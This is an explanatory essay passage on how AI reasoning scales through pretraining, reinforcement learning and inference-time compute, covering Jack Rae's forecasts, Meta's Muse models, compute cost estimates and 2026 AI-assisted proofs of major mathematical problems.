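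The resulting model solved some kinds of problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths tests, where the starting model had been strong, the score over many attempts stopped improving or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. However, Liu and colleagues started from a model already trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare RL with pretraining alone.

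Later experiments more directly tested Rae's hope about combining skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it on combinations of two. It learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the whole training process in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They found that RL extended a model's abilities when the tasks were just beyond what the model could reliably do, and that RL needed at least a little relevant pretraining.

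So RL can teach something new, at least new combinations, and it seems to need pretraining to supply the parts. That's close to what Rae described to Labenz. But the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, so it's better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much it contributes in a frontier model.

Sutskever questioned how far such skills spread. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student in his comparison practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career. He told Patel that companies may, without quite meaning to, choose RL training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. He also thought RL wasted compute, because a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade. A "value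 function", a running estimate of how well an attempt is going, could let the model learn from a bad step immediately. Sutskever said this would make RL faster, but he considered poor generalisation the deeper problem.

### Muse Spark and the three axes

Meta, Rae's next employer, later described its models in similar terms. *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) tracks progress along three scaling axes: pretraining, RL and "test-time reasoning". The post is a company statement and doesn't mention Rae, so its resemblance to his stacking claim doesn't show that he wrote or shaped it.

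Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining. It trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and estimated that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, had needed to reach the same level of performance. Meta added that the recipe was also much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", which presumably excludes the unreleased base models of its main rivals. If the estimate is right, large gains were still available from pretraining in 2026. That is compatible with Sutskever's remark that developers might find a different recipe when the data ran short.

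Meta reported that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily during RL training, which it took as a sign that the model was becoming more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. The result is encouraging for Rae's side of the new-skills argument, but sixteen attempts is far fewer than the number at which base models tended to overtake RL-trained ones in Yue and colleagues' tests. The pass@16 scores also come from the training problems. On held-out problems, Meta reported that accuracy rose smoothly but gave no many-attempts score.

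The third axis involved less thinking as well as more. Meta's RL rewarded correct answers and penalised long thinking. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, it lengthened its solutions again and improved further. The number of thinking tokens alone is therefore a poor measure of progress, since RL can change how much a model achieves with each one.

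Meta also ran several agents on a problem in parallel, which uses more total compute but adds little waiting time. It found that this performed better than having one agent think for longer, at a similar delay. Contemplating, the mode built on this method, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research.

Meta planned to use each model to check its method before training a larger one, an approach Fortune (2026) described as a "scaling ladder". Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 three months later, and Fortune (2026) reported that it still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. Outsiders can't work out how much each axis contributed to either model's results. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, and Meta's post doesn't compare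 models that differ along only one axis.

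## How far Rae expects reasoning to scale, and what has happened since

Rae ended his June 2025 talk by saying that models should scale their inference tokens to "millions or beyond", at least thirty times the highest thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro. He named no point at which the gains would stop. Two months earlier, he had told The Cognitive Revolution that thinking and reasoning had not reached their endpoint.

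Rae's example of this was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century. Rae says Ramanujan was cut off from other mathematicians and had a single textbook, but produced an enormous amount of new mathematics by working through its problems and extending them with his own theories. Rae wants models to think this deeply about "a very small set of knowledge" until they advance human understanding.

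The comparison combines a lot of thinking with very little reading, but language models are trained on far more text. Even Chinchilla's training text was almost three million times as long as a textbook of half a million tokens. Longer thinking alone doesn't change that, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

Rae said a model would be "building up knowledge and artifacts" as it thought, but he didn't explain how it would learn from them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows one way, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A neural network estimated the best moves and the chance of winning from a board position. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, so the two together played better than the network alone. DeepMind had this combination play 25,000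 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won each game. The improved network made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who won. In mathematics, programs can check proofs in a similar way. Most open-ended work has no such check, so it's unclear how far a model could teach itself there. Ord thought a version of this self-teaching loop for language models might lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

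### What Rae thought was still missing

Rae had worked on memory since joining DeepMind, and he didn't think it was solved. Models could already read a million or even ten million tokens at once, which he said was starting to approach the scale of a lifetime. He still expected breakthroughs, probably from something like the neural Turing machine or the differentiable neural computer. In these DeepMind designs, a network learns to write to a separate store and read from it later. Such a store could let a model keep a useful result from last week's thinking without keeping everything else it wrote that week.

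Agents, models that act through tools, were also a "super high priority" for Rae. He wanted them to handle many tools and a very open-ended range of actions, but he told Labenz that collecting training data for agents wasn't his area of expertise.

He also said models had a long way to go before people could trust their answers on open-ended tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that one difficulty is that errors in a model of the world can compound over longer plans. Thinking takes a game-playing model from roughly master level to far beyond world champion level, a gain of more than 600 Elo points, but the real world is much harder to model than a game. (Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points higher should take about 97% of the points.) If every step has a 99.9% chance of being right, a plan of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of containing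 no mistakes. This estimate is too pessimistic because models can catch some of their own errors, but a very good exam score is still weak evidence of how a model will do on a very long task.

Rae said that much better memory, deeper thinking and agents with open-ended tools would together "really feel like AGI to a lot of people." He added that current systems already felt like AGI to him, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a complex codebase in one attempt, which his team had considered futuristic three years earlier. He found it "hard to say" when AGI would arrive but felt it was coming quite fast. This isn't much of a forecast, because he gave no year and a system can feel like AGI well before it can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

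It is less clear whether Rae said outright that thinking alone won't reach AGI. A machine-generated summary from TubeGraph places that view about 23 minutes into the March 2025 Redpoint interview, along with the point that models must also learn to act in complex environments. The summary doesn't attribute the view to a speaker, so it could be Rae's or Shazeer's. It fits what Rae told The Cognitive Revolution less than three weeks later.

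### Deep Think

In 2025, Rae's main example of scaling reasoning further was Deep Think, which Google had announced at its I/O conference and was giving to selected testers. The user sends Deep Think a hard problem and comes back later, while it runs chains of thought in parallel and combines ideas from them.

Rae showed an animation of the system working on an algebra problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The system began with a proof by contradiction, explored one approach using Rolle's theorem and another using Newton's inequalities, then combined them into a correct proof. Rae admitted there was "not that much you can take away from this video", but he thought it looked cool.

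Combining chains could be better than picking the best one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and each chain has an independent 10% chance of finding each idea. One chain finds both 1% of the time. With 16 chains, there is about a 15% chance that at least one finds both, but about a 66% chance that both ideas appear somewhere among the 16. A system that can recognise the useful parts and combine them could therefore complete the proof much more often. Real chains come from the same model and tend to miss the same things, so the true advantage would be smaller.

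Deep Think rose from the 50th to the 65th percentile on the Olympiad. These percentiles are the share of participants it outscored, not the share of problems it solved. Rae didn't say how much more compute it used.

The larger jump came before Deep Think. Rae said the best model in January 2025 had "completely negligible performance" on the Olympiad, and 2.5 Pro was at the 50th percentile within months. o1 was already available in January, so the introduction of thinking models can't explain that jump.

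Rae was just as excited about long coding tasks. Some of his colleagues had asked Gemini to rebuild the system from DeepMind's DQN paper, a neural network that learned to play Atari games. Gemini wrote the algorithm, the training setup and an Atari emulator that could run some of the games. Rae said such work would once have taken him and his colleagues months and was now starting to take minutes. The anecdote is impressive, but DQN was a published method, so Gemini had a description to follow.

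### What the extra points cost

The strongest practical objection to Rae's forecast comes from the logarithmic scales on the charts. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score, going from 60% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute, and reaching 90% takes 1,000 times as much.

Ord was concerned about who pays for this. A developer pays for pretraining once, but thinking costs money every time the model is used. Forethought published his essay in February 2025, when it looked as though pretraining might have stalled. If inference-time compute per task rises 100-fold, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Ord pointed out that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than human workers. He saw some benefit in this, since researchers could study such systems before they transformed society.

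He also offered a rule of thumb for converting between the two kinds of compute:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, an order of magnitude (ten times) more inference-time compute is worth about five times more pretraining. The millionfold increase that Rae imagined users wanting would be worth about 16,000 times more pretraining, if the rule held that far. Ord warned that it might not, because many methods of using extra inference-time compute reach a plateau, and getting past it takes new research. But OpenAI had shown that extra compute could keep helping over a wider range. When it ran o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles with 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, the scores were still rising.

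Ord expected the largest gains on tasks with checkable solutions and on tasks that take people a long time. That partly answers the cost objection, since nobody has to pay for 1,000 times more thinking on a question that doesn't need it.

Shazeer gave another answer in the Redpoint interview. Inference was so cheap, he said, that there was plenty of room to use more of it. According to TubeGraph, he put the price of one operation below 10^-18 dollars, which works out to over a million tokens per dollar. At that price, a billion tokens of thinking would cost about $1,000. Long chains of thought cost more than this because attention often leaves chips waiting for data from memory. Rae added that inference doesn't need hardware as tightly connected as pretraining does. Companies can spread it across many data centres, which should also lower the price.

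Prices have since fallen fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. The time this takes to cancel a cost increase is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of 13. Under the assumption of 10 points per tenfold increase:

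| Compute per question | Points gained | Time until the new score costs what the old one did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 10 | About 11 months |
| 100 times as much | 20 | About 22 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 30 | About 2 years and 8 months |

At the average rate, falling prices would take about five and a half years to cancel a millionfold increase. The price in Epoch's example fell much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

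This is a good reply for anyone who can wait, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the best available answer now and must pay today's price. The estimate also covers every reason a given score gets cheaper to reach, including better base models. Part of the price fall therefore comes from models that need less thinking, and developers would have to keep finding such improvements for the fall to continue.

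RL training faces a separate limit. Epoch AI argued in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) that developers couldn't keep increasing RL compute tenfold every few months. Epoch thought RL might use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as they did, roughly fourfold a year. Ord later argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that increasing RL compute also improves performance less than increasing inference-time compute does. He read o1's two charts as showing that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference-time compute.

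If Sutskever was right in November 2025 that companies already used more compute for RL than for pretraining, the period of easy growth in RL compute was ending by then. Models still kept improving through 2026. Even if RL compute grows more slowly, developers can improve their training methods and base models, and users can run the models for longer.

### New mathematics in 2026

Rae hoped that very long thinking would eventually produce new knowledge. That happened about fifteen months later, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on 8 September 2026. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

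If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. That is inference-time compute on the scale Rae had in mind, but the agents worked in parallel. Ramanujan thought alone for years, and a model would also have to generate a single chain of thought one token at a time. Noam Brown of OpenAI has described the time that large amounts of inference take as a bottleneck, in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. Parallel agents can get around this bottleneck when a problem can be divided up, and Meta relied on the same advantage when it used them in Muse Spark.

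How much the agents worked out for themselves is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Writing that many lines takes well over the "millions" of tokens Rae mentioned, although that isn't the same as one continuous chain of thought. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. Alpöge guided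 the approach for much of the work but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Both results strongly support Rae's forecast about long computation, but they don't test his forecast about learning from little data, because the systems that found these proofs had trained on far more mathematics than one textbook contains. To test that, researchers would have to restrict what a model reads about a subject and measure how much of the rest it can work out.

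Ramanujan also came up with many of his own questions, whereas people had posed both of these problems long before. In the Redpoint interview, one of the two guests called asking new questions the hardest part of original mathematics and was more confident that models would solve existing problems. Web Directions reports that Brown thinks current models lack research taste, the ability to pick out promising directions.

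The proofs also can't show how much thinking time contributed, because the models that produced them were built on better base models and had better training than those of 2025. Giving an older model the same 88 hours and 10,000 agents would help separate the effect of thinking time from that of these improvements.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) has a comparison that comes closer. Meta ran two of its models, Muse Spark 1.3 and the newer Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on the kinds of task it had focused on in post-training against their scores on unfamiliar tasks. More inference-time compute improved both models by similar amounts on the unfamiliar tasks. But when the two models scored the same on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model.

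That fits Rae's claim that the gains from thinking come on top of those from pretraining, though the similar gains for both models suggest that the two effects add rather than multiply. The two models may have differed in other ways, and the chart plots one score against another, so it doesn't directly show how much the scores improved per unit of compute.

Meta also advertised progress on two of the gaps Rae had named. It trained Muse Wonder to remember important details about a user across conversations, and to keep working on long tasks by trying other approaches when it gets stuck. Remembering a user's details is useful, but still some way from the lifelong memory Rae described.

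### Easy questions that models still miss

Reliability has improved less than the mathematics might suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, those five averaged 86%. The lower figure is more relevant to an agent that has to get hundreds of small things right in a row.

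Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is probably because a model can only use the information it extracted from the image. If it miscounted the objects in a picture, a longer chain of thought may just build on the wrong count.
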